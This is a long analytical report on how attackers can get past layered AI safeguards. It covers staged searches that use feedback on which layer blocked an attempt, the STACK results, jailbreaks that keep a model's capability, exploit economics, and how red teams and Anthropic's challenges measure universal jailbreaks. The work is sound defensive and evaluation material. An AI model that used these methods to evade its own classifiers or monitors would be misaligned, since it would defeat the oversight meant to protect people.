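Suppose the attacker learns which layer blocked each attempt and can keep the part of the input that already worked. The attacker needs about 1,000 attempts to pass the first layer. Keeping the part that worked and varying the rest, the attacker then needs about 1,000 more to pass the second layer and another 1,000 to pass the third, for a total of about 3,000. In general, if each of k layers passes a share p of the candidates, a blind search takes 1/pᵏ attempts on average and a staged search takes k/p.

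| Independent layers | Average attempts, blind search | Average attempts, staged search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 million | 2,000 |
| 3 | 1 billion | 3,000 |
| 5 | 1,000 trillion | 5,000 |

Although the layers are equally independent in both cases, each extra layer makes the blind search a thousand times longer but adds only a thousand attempts to the staged search.

The attacker needs both to learn which layer blocked each attempt and to be able to reuse the parts that worked. An attacker with only one of these advantages still needs a billion attempts.

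The figure of 3,000 also assumes that the parts don't interfere with one another. Suppose that after a change aimed at a later layer, the input still passes each earlier layer only half the time. Passing the second layer then takes about 2,000 attempts and passing the third about 4,000, for a total of 7,000. If the input still passes each earlier layer only one time in ten, the total is 111,000. The search takes as long as a blind one only when progress on one layer doesn't help at all with the next. Layers with conflicting requirements can therefore slow a staged search far more than layers that only fail independently.

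Keeping partial progress saves time in other kinds of work too. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches each had a thousand parts. Customers kept telephoning, and when either watchmaker put down an unfinished piece of work to answer, it fell apart. Tempus built each watch in one go, so a call could undo hundreds of steps. Hora built stable units of ten parts, joined ten of those into a larger unit, and made the watch from ten of the larger units, so a call undid only a few steps.

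Simon estimated that if there is a 1% chance of a call each time a watchmaker adds a part, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. He undercounted the work in Hora's finished units, and an exact calculation gives about 2,000 times. Simon argued that complex organisms could evolve much faster if there were stable intermediate forms. For an attacker, an intermediate form is a partly successful input that they can recognise and keep.

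An attacker can learn which layer blocked an attempt from an error message, from how long the refusal took, or from practice on a similar system. Defenders can hide which layer blocked it, but they never see the feedback the attacker gets from practising elsewhere.

### The Wi-Fi PIN flaw of 2011

A flaw in home routers is a real case with numbers close to those in the example. Wi-Fi Protected Setup, a standard, lets people connect devices to a home network without typing a long password. In one version, a device only had to present the router's eight-digit PIN. Eight digits allow 100 million combinations, but the last digit was a checksum that anyone could calculate from the other seven, which left 10 million valid codes.

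The researcher Stefan Viehböck found that an attacker did not have to search through all 10 million possible WPS PINs. *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability*, published by the CERT Coordination Center in December 2011, reports that the router's reply to a wrong PIN revealed whether the first half was correct. An attacker could therefore find the first four digits in at most 10,000 attempts and the three unknown digits of the second half in at most 1,000, for a maximum of 11,000.

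If a manufacturer chooses PINs at random, the two halves are independent, so multiplying 10,000 by 1,000 gives the right number of codes. But that number greatly overstates the attacker's work, because the router confirmed each half separately.

The Register's *Wi-Fi Protected Setup easily unlocked by security flaw* (2011) put the attack time at a couple of hours. At the same guessing rate, trying all 10 million codes would have taken about two and a half months.

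Many routers reportedly had no limit on wrong guesses. The manufacturer Technicolor locked its routers for five minutes after five attempts, but found in its own test that the 11,000 guesses needed to cover every PIN would still take about 189 hours, or nearly eight days. The lockout therefore gave little protection. It would have been ample if the router had checked the PIN as a whole, because trying all 10 million codes with the same delays would have taken around twenty years.

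Technicolor said it would change the limit so that ten wrong codes locked the PIN feature until the owner reset it, which would leave an attacker very few guesses. The CERT Coordination Center knew of no practical solution for the flaw itself and advised people to turn the feature off.

The PIN case shows that independent secrets protect a system much less once an attacker can confirm them one at a time. The parallel with a stack of different safeguards is not exact, because the PIN was a single check split in two. For example, the parts of an input aimed at different filters can interfere with each other, which the two halves of a PIN cannot do.

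### Results on a layered AI pipeline

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026), a study by the non-profit research group FAR.AI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested whether an attacker can exploit the structure of an AI stack in a similar way. On a set of clearly harmful requests to a layered pipeline, the best conventional attack succeeded 0% of the time, an attack aimed at the pipeline's layers succeeded 71% of the time, and an attack transferred from another system succeeded 33% of the time.

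The 0% and 71% figures are for the same defences and the same requests. A developer who tested this stack only with existing attacks would have seen none succeed. Those attacks were not designed to get past the filters, so their failure was weak evidence that the stack would stop an attacker who planned for them.

The percentages depend on the conditions of the test. The researchers built the pipeline from openly available models, probably much smaller than the ones in commercial services. They also set the filters to refuse 15% of harmless requests, which favoured the defence, since few real services could tolerate that many. But the attacker in the 71% result could see which layer had blocked each failed attempt. The study counted a request as answered if any of 40 versions of it succeeded, so 71% is not the chance that a single attempt will work.

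The transferred attack needed no such feedback from the target during development, and it left fewer traces because only the final attempts reached the target. But to save time, the researchers selected their best candidates by checking them against the target's separate layers, which an outsider may be unable to do. Their output filter also read only complete answers. The researchers say the transferred attack would not have worked against a filter that checks an answer while the model is still producing it, as some services do.

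The layers still gave some protection, since even the 71% was lower than the success rate of the best conventional attack against the same model without filters. One reason was that the parts of the input that targeted the filters sometimes made the model's answer less helpful or relevant. The researchers thought a later version of the attack could take this into account. They also report finding vulnerabilities in Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 by attacking individual components, so the general problem extends beyond their test pipeline, though the percentages apply only to that pipeline.

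### The loss of capability under jailbreaks

This interference suggests an objection to the whole argument, which is that disguising a request conflicts with getting a useful answer. An answer that passes the output filter may have lost the detail that made it dangerous, and each further layer adds another constraint. If the objection is right, attackers may find joint bypasses but gain little from them.

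In Anthropic's own measurements, attacks of the type that had defeated the older classifiers also made the model worse at answering questions. Cunningham and colleagues applied two such attacks to harmless questions from GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly without an attack, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. The questions have four options, so the lower score is only slightly better than the roughly 25% expected from guessing.

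In the same results, one attack damaged the model's abilities far less than the other. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that attackers could probably develop jailbreaks that preserved more of those abilities.

Four months later, another group at Anthropic reported tests of 28 jailbreaks on Claude models of different strengths (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*). The tests used five sets of science questions, mostly about biology. An automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking evaded Anthropic's classifier on 92% to 100% of harmful biology requests, depending on the model, and reduced the models' scores by less than 5%.

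That percentage is a share of the model's original score. Measured the same way, the two attacks in the January paper lowered Opus 4's score by about 56% and 34%. The comparison is imperfect because Zhu and colleagues tested newer models and used each jailbreak's best result from ten ways of asking the question, to imitate an attacker who tries to get the most out of it.

Jailbreaks also degraded stronger models less in general. The average loss across the 28 jailbreaks was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the study, and 7.7% for Opus 4.6, the strongest, when it was allowed the most time to reason. If this trend continues, each new generation of models will weaken the objection, because a more capable model can follow a request that would have confused an earlier one.

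A typical jailbreak still faced the trade-off between evasion and usefulness that the objection describes. Most of the 28 jailbreaks hardly ever got past the current classifier, so their low average loss would be of little use to an attacker. Some of the more complex ones evaded it between 52% and 92% of the time, but they reduced the model's performance by about a third. An attacker needs only one method that largely avoids the trade-off, though. Boundary Point Jailbreaking did so, and Zhu and colleagues found that versions better at evading the classifier did no more damage to the model's answers.

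The evasion figures come from just 25 harmful requests and describe the classifier alone. An exchange counted as evasion if the classifier did not block it, whether or not the model gave a useful answer. The losses were measured on harmless questions, on the assumption that dangerous ones would give similar results. All the models belong to one family.

Jailbreaks may also reduce performance more on long and difficult tasks. Across the models, the average loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires the most reasoning of the five tests, and 12.0% on a test that mainly requires recalling facts. In a preliminary experiment, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average when a version of Opus 4.6 trained without the usual refusals worked through a task as an agent. This average does not show how much performance an attacker would lose by using the best jailbreak on such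 a task.

Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases, which are developers' structured arguments that a system is safe enough, should not rely on jailbreaks making a model much less capable. Their multiple-choice results support this advice for questions a model can answer in one or two exchanges. The evidence is weaker for the long processes that worried the biosecurity experts Anthropic consulted, where a 40% loss could still make a real difference.

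## When finding a joint bypass is worth the cost

An attacker who could find a joint bypass may still not look for one if the search would cost more than the bypass would bring in. Security economists have studied this decision mainly for thieves who exploit flaws in ordinary software, but much of their reasoning also applies to AI safeguards.

### The attacker's calculation

Let F be the cost of finding the bypass and c the cost of using it once. Let n be the number of uses, s the chance that a use succeeds, and v the value of a success. The search pays if:

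n × s × v > F + n × c

F is a fixed cost, mostly researchers' time, that the attacker pays once, whether the bypass then works against one target or a thousand. The attacker pays c at every use. c includes adapting the attack to the target, hiding it, turning the result into money, and the risk of punishment. The attacker breaks even after F / (s × v − c) uses. If c is greater than s × v, the average return per use, the attacker never recovers F.

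Suppose a search costs $500,000 and finds a bypass worth $20,000 against each target. For simplicity, assume the bypass always works and costs nothing to use. Against one target, the attacker loses $480,000. Against 40 targets that share the defence, the attacker takes in $800,000, for a profit of $300,000. The attacker breaks even at 25 targets.

Under less generous assumptions, the attacker needs more targets. If the bypass works on 80% of targets and each attempt costs $1,000, a target brings in $15,000 on average, and the attacker needs 34. If the search also has only a 50% chance of finding a bypass, the attacker needs 67, so 40 are no longer enough.

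A thief might spend $500,000 to break into the 40 organisations in the example, even though none of them has close to that much to take. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, warn organisations against judging this risk only by what a thief could take from them. They studied thieves who use one unreported flaw in widely installed software to rob many organisations. Such a thief adds up the gains from every organisation that runs the software, so each organisation has to consider what the others are worth as well.

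The uses do not have to be separate victims. With a universal jailbreak, each use can be another question to the same AI model.

### Exposure and the time until a fix

Every use of a bypass gives the defender a chance to notice it. Schechter and Smith describe a serial thief, who robs one victim after another until somebody discovers the flaw and the software's maker fixes it. If each theft has a chance d of exposing the flaw, and there is an unlimited supply of equally attractive victims, the thief gets 1/d thefts on average. The flaw is then worth:

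(expected gain from a theft − expected punishment) / d

Doubling d halves the value of the flaw, even if the defenders never stop a theft or convict anyone. The effect is smaller when the thief has a limited number of targets. The table shows the example with 40 targets worth $20,000 each.

| Chance that each use exposes the flaw | Average number of uses | Average total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | $800,000 |
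| 1% | 33.1 | $662,000 |
| 2% | 27.7 | $554,000 |
| 4% | 20.1 | $402,000 |
| 8% | 12.1 | $241,000 |

The $500,000 search breaks even when the chance of exposure is about 2.6%, so it makes money at 2% and loses money at 4%.

These figures assume that every organisation installs the fix at once. Schechter and Smith point out that users can be slow to do so, which gives the thief more time. The developer of a hosted AI model is in a better position because it can change the safeguards on its servers for every customer at the same time.

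A thief can also attack all the targets at once, before anyone can distribute a fix. Schechter and Smith call this parallel theft. The main danger is that one attack exposes the whole operation and the thief loses all the loot. Suppose each additional target adds one percentage point to this risk. The thief then does best by attacking about 50 targets, with about an even chance of keeping the loot. At $20,000 per target, the expected gain is about $500,000, which barely covers the cost of the search.

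If the targets have identical defences, however, Schechter and Smith expect each further target to add very little risk once the thief has attacked the first. If each target added only a tenth of a percentage point to the risk, the thief would attack about 500 targets and could expect to gain about $5 million. A shared defence can therefore give an attacker more targets and make each additional one less risky. But an automated parallel attack cannot adapt to each victim, and a sudden flood of break-ins is hard to hide.

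### The market for undisclosed flaws

Someone who finds a flaw but has no use for it can sell it. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about, and so has had zero days to fix. Brokers buy zero-days and exploits (working attacks built on them) for governments and other customers.

How long a flaw stays secret affects what a buyer can get from it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) presents a study by RAND, a US research organisation, of 207 exploits and the flaws behind them. The exploits came from a private research group and dated from 2002 to 2016. The flaws had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years before they became public. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.7% of the flaws the group was keeping secret.

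In the worked example, a thief who robs one target a month needs 25 months to recover the cost of the search. A flaw with an average life would last more than three times that long, but at least a quarter of the flaws in the study would have become public before the thief broke even.

The Intercept (2017) reported that flaws in widely available programs did not become public any faster than other flaws. If this is true in general, an attacker who chooses a popular program gets more targets and no less time to attack them. But Ablon found no statistically significant differences between types of flaw, and thought limited data was the likely reason.

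The study's figures have other limits. About 40% of the flaws were still undisclosed when it came out, according to Threatpost, so the average life depends partly on an estimate of how much longer those flaws would last. The research group served as a proxy for a state, and a state that uses a flaw sparingly will probably keep it secret for longer than a thief who robs a new victim every month. Ablon cautions that the results apply only to similar collections of flaws. A later RAND project, which modelled investment in cyber weapons for the US Marine Corps, also had difficulty with the number and quality of public sources on how long exploits last.

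Prices for phone exploits are the best guide to what buyers will pay for something like a joint bypass. A phone has several layers of protection, and an attacker usually needs a chain of exploits to get through them all. SecurityWeek reported in 2023 that Operation Zero, a Russian broker, had raised its top offer for a full chain against iPhones or Android phones from $200,000 to $20 million. More recently, ForkLog reported that another broker, Crowdfense, was offering up to $7 million for iPhone exploits and up to $5 million for Android exploits.

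These are advertised offers, and perhaps nobody has received that much. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a working draft that grades the evidence for such prices, does not count brokers' price lists as confirmed sales. It grades the evidence as stronger for the $900,000 that the company Azimuth reportedly received for unlocking the iPhone of an attacker in San Bernardino, California, because several news outlets reported the sale with named sources. Manufacturers also pay people who report flaws to them. ForkLog reports that Google's record payment in 2022 was $605,000, for a chain of five flaws in Android.

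A flaw can sell for a high price without having been expensive to find. More than 70% of the exploits in Ablon's study took a month or less to develop once the group had the flaw, and a month of a developer's time does not cost millions of dollars. Much of the price presumably reflects how rare the flaw is and what the buyer can do with it. In a threat model, the price still sets a rough upper limit on what a wealthy attacker has to spend, because an attacker who can buy a bypass does not need to search for one.

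The chance to resell a flaw makes searching for one worthwhile for people who would never carry out an attack themselves. But each buyer who uses the flaw may expose it, so selling it widely can destroy its value.

### Attackers with different budgets

An attacker also has to be able to afford the search. In 2024, RAND divided attacks on AI companies into five classes according to the resources behind them. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, use the same classes, with these upper limits for a single operation:

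| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| 2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies |
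| 4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Several years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their highest priorities |

Attackers in the first two classes can't afford the $500,000 search, however profitable it might be, but a class 3 group could. Class 3 also includes insiders, who have much less money than a criminal group but already have access to the organisation. The first three classes correspond roughly to the attackers Anthropic considered when it protected the weights of Claude Opus 4, and the last two to the state programmes it excluded.

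A state may pay much less for an attack than these budgets suggest. RAND (2024) gives $500,000 as an example of what it might cost to buy or develop an exploit that runs code through the Chrome browser. A state that already has such an exploit can reuse it, and RAND says that another attack then costs much less than starting from nothing. A defender who compares the full price of a bypass with the value of a single system may therefore wrongly conclude that no state would attack it.

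Expensive tools can also reach attackers who could never have developed them. According to iVerify, a phone security company, attackers used Coruna and DarkSword, two iPhone exploit chains first reported in March 2026, against large numbers of ordinary users. If a chain leaks or its price falls, an attacker can use it without paying for the original search. A threat model that considers only what attackers could find for themselves omits this risk.

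### The monoculture dispute

The worked example suggests that organisations should avoid sharing a defence, but security researchers have disagreed about this for more than twenty years. *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly* (2003), by Geer and colleagues, argued that Microsoft's dominance of operating systems had created a monoculture, a term from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's harvest if every farmer grows the same crop. Similarly, if most of the world's computers had the same flaws, one attack could work against nearly all of them. Geer and colleagues wanted governments to reduce their dependence on a single system. A trade association whose members included competitors of Microsoft published the paper, but its argument would apply whoever made the dominant system.

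In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), Birman and Schneider agreed that a monoculture is vulnerable to attacks on flaws in the software itself. But many attacks exploit mistakes in how people set up their systems, and those mistakes are easier to avoid with a single well-understood system than when an organisation has to configure and maintain several. Birman and Schneider favoured keeping the monoculture and adding automated diversity, in which software makes each copy slightly different internally.

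The disagreement depends on how much the defences cost to break. In the worked example, suppose each of the 40 organisations replaces the shared defence with one of its own. If each new defence costs $25,000 to break, no attack pays, because a target is worth only $20,000. If each costs $15,000 to break, all 40 attacks pay, and the thief makes a total profit of $200,000. A shared defence that cost $1 million to break would have made the whole series of thefts unprofitable.

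Separate defences therefore protect these organisations only if each defence costs more to break than the thief would gain from breaking it. A small firm that writes its own login system may not be able to make it that strong, while a large supplier can spread the cost of a much stronger system over all its customers. But as more customers join, the total value protected by the shared defence grows, so the supplier has to keep making it harder to break.

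One flaw in a shared defence can affect every customer. Cylance's antivirus product, for example, used a machine-learning model to decide whether a file was malicious. In July 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber, who had studied a copy of the product, announced a single method that got most of several hundred malicious files past the model. They did not need to find a new flaw for each file or customer, because the customers relied on the same model.

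Cylance's owner, BlackBerry, disputed that the bypass was universal, saying it affected one component of the product, and promised customers a fix within days. The researchers had bypassed one layer, so a customer with other safeguards might still have stopped an attack. But an attacker who wanted to reach many of Cylance's customers no longer had to work out how to defeat that layer for each one.

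### The cost of searching with AI

Once a skilled team has done the research needed to find a bypass, it may be able to search for another at much lower cost. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute found a reusable bypass of Anthropic's classifiers after months of research, followed by a search that took about $330 and 660,000 queries. The $330 does not include getting past the model's own refusals, and the search used accounts exempt from bans, which would have added to the cost on ordinary accounts. Most of the expense was probably the research, so the result is weak evidence that an inexperienced attacker with a few hundred dollars could do the same.

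AI agents might also lower the cost of the research. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) describes a flaw's value as the payoff a buyer can expect from it, minus the costs of finding and maintaining it, the risk of exposure and the loss of value over time. Ellis argues that AI makes flaws cheaper for both attackers and defenders to find, so an exploit will probably stay useful for less time. He gives rediscovery rates of 10% to 22% a year for 2017, well above the 5.7% in Ablon's study, and thinks AI is pushing them higher. Ellis is arguing about where the market is going and does not claim to have measured how much cheaper a search has become.

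iVerify draws a narrower conclusion. It accepts that AI has made it cheaper to find flaws in iPhones but says that turning one into a working attack still requires techniques that specialists keep private. OpenAI's conclusion that Astra can do both jobs, given suitable tools and access, casts doubt on how long this distinction will last, although it was not specifically about iPhones. Neither company published what such an attack would cost.

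Cheaper searches don't help attackers if the useful life of a bypass shrinks by even more. Suppose AI cuts the cost of the $500,000 search to $100,000, but also helps defenders fix the flaw after ten uses instead of 40. The attacker takes in $200,000, for a profit of $100,000. If defenders fix the flaw after four uses, the attacker loses $20,000. Defenders who can quickly update every copy of a system may therefore benefit from AI even if it makes searches cheaper, while those who depend on customers to install updates are more likely to lose out.

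### Where the assumption is too pessimistic

Planning for a joint bypass can waste money. Herley (2014), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, criticises the traditional threat model, in which a determined attacker tries everything against one user and the user must block every attack. Herley accepts this model for systems that need very strong protection, but not for the two billion people then online. Even with two million attackers, there would be a thousand users for each attacker. Most users ignored most security advice without regular harm, which would be hard to explain if each had a persistent attacker.

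The traditional model also gives defenders no way to decide which threat to address first. If anything short of a complete defence is useless, almost every individual security measure is worthless. Herley instead asks whether an attack is profitable on average, after counting failures and the cost of finding suitable victims.

Finding those victims can be harder than breaking into their computers. In one of Herley's examples, only one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed. The attacker therefore has to find visible signs that are 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. Herley's figures for mammograms imply that a positive result is only about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among those without it, so an attacker with a test that good would still waste far too many attacks.

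Access is also difficult to turn into money. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need accomplices to move the money out of reach, and each accomplice is useful only once or twice. Herley reports that one network of hijacked computers sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 but apparently earned its operators only $2.7 million. The v in the inequality may therefore be much smaller than a defender would guess from the technical seriousness of a break-in.

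Financial attackers therefore tend to prefer attacks that they can repeat against many people at little extra cost. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an earlier paper by Herley, argues that anyone who puts effort into individual victims has to choose people worth much more than average. Targeting works only if a few people hold most of the value and the attacker can see who they are.

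A universal jailbreak of a leading AI model avoids several of these difficulties. The attacker already knows which system to attack, and asking each further question takes very little effort. But instructions for a weapon do not supply the materials, equipment or practical skill needed to use them, so each answer may be worth less than its content suggests.

The profit test works less well for attackers who do not want money. Schechter and Smith note that terrorists gain from the damage itself, even if they take nothing, and may think they have little to lose if caught. A state may value a single secret more than anything a thief could sell. The inequality still applies if v includes what these attackers want, but a defender cannot estimate that value from the price of stolen data.

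Whether to plan for a joint bypass therefore depends on the attacker as well as the target. A thief who wants to reuse an attack elsewhere would gain little from breaking into a water company's custom-built control system, but a hostile state might fund a long search for a way into that one system. The company should plan for a joint bypass if it expects such a state to attack it. A dental practice with ordinary software and a few thousand dollars' worth of data faces no such attacker. It would do better to spend its money on updates and backups than on testing whether one file can get past both its email filter and its antivirus program.

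The dental practice may still suffer from a joint bypass that someone develops for use against thousands of similar businesses. The practice can do little to make the shared software harder to break, but the companies that supply it can. The same division of responsibility makes sense for AI services. A shop that uses a chatbot to answer questions about returns has little reason to pay for months of testing, because a jailbreak gives an attacker almost nothing of value. If the underlying model can also help with biological weapons or advanced cyber attacks, its developer has to assume that someone will pay to search for a jailbreak.

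## How red teams test for joint bypasses

A developer who expects someone to search for a joint bypass needs to know how much effort the search would take. The most direct way to find out is to have a red team try it. How much the developer learns depends largely on decisions made before the red team starts.

### The order of a sound test

The developer first gives the red team the same access that the attacker in the threat model would have. This covers the type of account, whether the service bans accounts after repeated failures, what the testers know about the layers, and whether a failed attempt reveals which layer blocked it. Testers who know which layer blocked them can work on one layer at a time instead of guessing at what would get past them all. The developer also sets a budget of hours, queries and money, because a failure to find a bypass means little unless readers know how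 hard the testers looked.

Next, the developer should choose the harmful tasks before testing starts, so that nobody can later drop the ones that testers easily got the model to do. The list also has to cover the whole domain, because protection can be uneven even within one category of misuse. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which describes this unevenness, models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

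The developer then counts an attack as successful only if it passes every layer and gives the attacker a useful answer. The attack fails if the output filter removes the answer or the disguise makes it useless. Testers should attack the system that customers use, not only a laboratory copy, because mistakes in the connections between layers can also let attacks through. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that bugs in their infrastructure could work as jailbreaks, however good the classifiers were.

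Testers run the same set of attacks through each layer alone and then through the whole stack. They should record every layer's result for every attack, even if an earlier layer has already blocked it. Otherwise the log will not show which attacks two layers both miss. When the model refuses, the output filter has no harmful answer to check, so testers can supply answers from a version of the model trained without refusals.

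The table gives invented results for 1,000 attacks on a stack of three layers. A layer's conditional miss rate is the share of attacks reaching it that it misses.

| Layer | Miss rate alone, on all 1,000 attacks | Attacks that reach it in the stack | Attacks it misses in the stack | Conditional miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Model's refusals | 20% | 100 | 60 | 60% |
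| Output filter | 5% | 60 | 24 | 40% |

Multiplying the separate miss rates gives a predicted joint miss rate of 0.1%, or one of the 1,000 attacks. The stack actually let through 24, or 2.4%. The model refuses 80% of all attacks but only 40% of those that get past the input filter. The output filter also does much worse in the stack than alone, but it is still worth having because it cuts successful attacks from 60 to 24.

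Conditional miss rates can also check a common argument for layering. OpenAI argues in *GPT-5.6*, an account of that model's safeguards, that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and that its safeguards would still stop an attacker who completed one of them. Miss rates measured separately on all attacks cannot support this claim, because it concerns attackers who have already had some success.

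Finally, the testers study the 24 attacks that got through, and those that nearly did, to design better ones. The joint miss rate becomes less informative at this stage because it depends on how well the testers choose attacks. The developer instead records how many hours, queries and dollars the testers needed to find the first joint bypass, and how many of the other tasks that bypass works on.

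### How Anthropic scores a universal jailbreak

Participants in Anthropic's programme look for one strategy that gets detailed answers to all eight weapons questions. To decide what counts as detailed, Cunningham and colleagues put each question to a model without safeguards and use its answers to create a rubric, a list of the key information a good answer contains. Language models grade the answers a participant obtains against the rubric, and an answer passes if it earns at least half the unguarded model's score.

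Suppose the unguarded model's answer to one question covers 20 items on the rubric. An attacker's answer then passes if it covers at least 10. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it passes on at least six of the eight questions, but Cunningham and colleagues report separately on attacks that pass on all eight.

The method comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The grader is instructed to check that key terms appear in the right context, look for technical understanding and concrete steps, and consider whether an incomplete answer makes significant progress. This measures how much of the expected information an answer contains, but nobody tests whether the answer's steps work. An answer with a serious mistake could therefore pass, and the unguarded model's answer may contain mistakes too.

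Other testers define a universal jailbreak differently, so their counts can't be compared with Anthropic's. The UK AI Security Institute uses the term for attacks that work across a range of malicious requests. FAR.AI requires success on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has drafted a common scale for jailbreaks that help with cyber attacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, each jailbreak gets four scores from zero to three, for how much capability the attacker gains, how many kinds of attack the jailbreak works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The gain in capability matters most, so a jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools gets a low rating even if it is very easy to use. The score for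 ease of finding reflects development effort, which a count of answered questions leaves out. Two attacks may both pass on eight questions even though one took ten minutes to develop and the other took a month. The Forum was still collecting comments on the draft and advised against relying on it yet.

### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic first tested its classifiers in a private programme, with a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to find a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. None succeeded. But Anthropic acknowledged that the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power to be practical, and later developed a more usable version.

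From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded version of the same model. The challenge had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh.

Anthropic judged only one of the four jailbreaks to be universal. It considered another borderline because the participant had to give the model parts of the answer to pass the last question and make substantial changes to pass some of the others. The other two participants also got detailed answers to all eight questions, but their jailbreaks did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four successful participants $55,000 in total.

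The private programme's failure and the public challenge's success are less different than they look. If people found universal jailbreaks at a steady average of one per 3,700 hours, they would find none in 3,000 hours about 44% of the time. The defences, questions and rules differed, so this calculation cannot show that the two systems were equally strong. But 3,000 hours without a success would be unsurprising even if people could break the system with a similar amount of work.

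All 339 participants passed the first question, perhaps because Anthropic counted only people who had passed it. Just four passed the eighth, so a test with a single question would have been a poor guide to how hard it was to find a universal jailbreak.

Two features of the challenge helped the attackers. First, an automated grader showed participants whether each answer was detailed enough. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. The grader and the levels together let participants search in stages, since someone stuck on the sixth question knew that the approach had worked on the first five. Second, Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. On a live service, it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and closed gaps as it found them.

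The grader made mistakes as well. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and about 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that running the grader again would have changed 0.26% of all results. With only four complete successes, though, one wrong verdict on the last question could have changed the outcome noticeably, so Anthropic regraded the submissions of two participants who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth.

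### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Anthropic had also run a fixed test with 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 86% succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. That left about 440 successful prompts, yet it took hundreds of people until the sixth day of the public challenge to get through all eight questions. The fixed test counted single prompts, while the challenge required answers to every question. A fixed test can make a defence look weaker or stronger than a search does, and nobody can calculate one result from the other.

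A fixed test is easy to repeat, so developers can use it to compare versions of a layer, but they may improve the score without improving the defence. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying only on synthetic benchmarks can lead to overfitting, where a defence works well on the limited cases in the test and poorly on others. They consider regular red-teaming by people essential. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) describes the problem more generally, reporting that defences that had passed fixed tests failed once attackers adapted to them. The STACK results followed the same pattern.

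Even when testers use only published techniques, their choice of attacks can greatly affect how many jailbreaks they find. For the leaderboard it launched in July 2026, FAR.AI collected more than 60 publicly documented techniques. It combined them into 1,000 random attacks and 500 attacks guided by experts, and tried every attack on four models. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, 63 of the universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 came from the random attacks and 385 from the guided ones. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 and 231.

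If each attack counts once, 1.8% of the random attacks on Gemini were universal jailbreaks, compared with 46% of the guided ones. For Grok, the shares were 6.3% and 77%. A tester who ran only the random attacks would have greatly underestimated what an expert could do with the same techniques. In November 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published a case study of a related problem, showing how the choice of attack policy can make evaluations of monitors misleading.

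### The red-team counts of January 2026

A January 2026 study by Cunningham and colleagues compares four versions of Anthropic's defence. The first uses separate input and output classifiers, the second uses a single classifier that reads each answer in the context of its request, and the third works in two stages, with a small classifier making the first check. In the fourth, a detector that reads the model's internal activations replaces the small classifier, and its score also counts towards the final decision on suspicious exchanges.

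| Defence | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 100,000 queries | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.2 |
| One classifier reading both sides | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 3.2 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 |

The study gives the counts and rates. The intervals are calculated from the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare events occur if they are independent and have a constant average rate. A count of 13 is compatible with a true average from 6.9 to 22.2, and dividing those limits by 695,000 gives the interval in the first row. A count of two is compatible with averages from 0.24 to 7.2, so the interval in the second row is much wider relative to its rate and covers nearly all of the interval for the separate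 classifiers.

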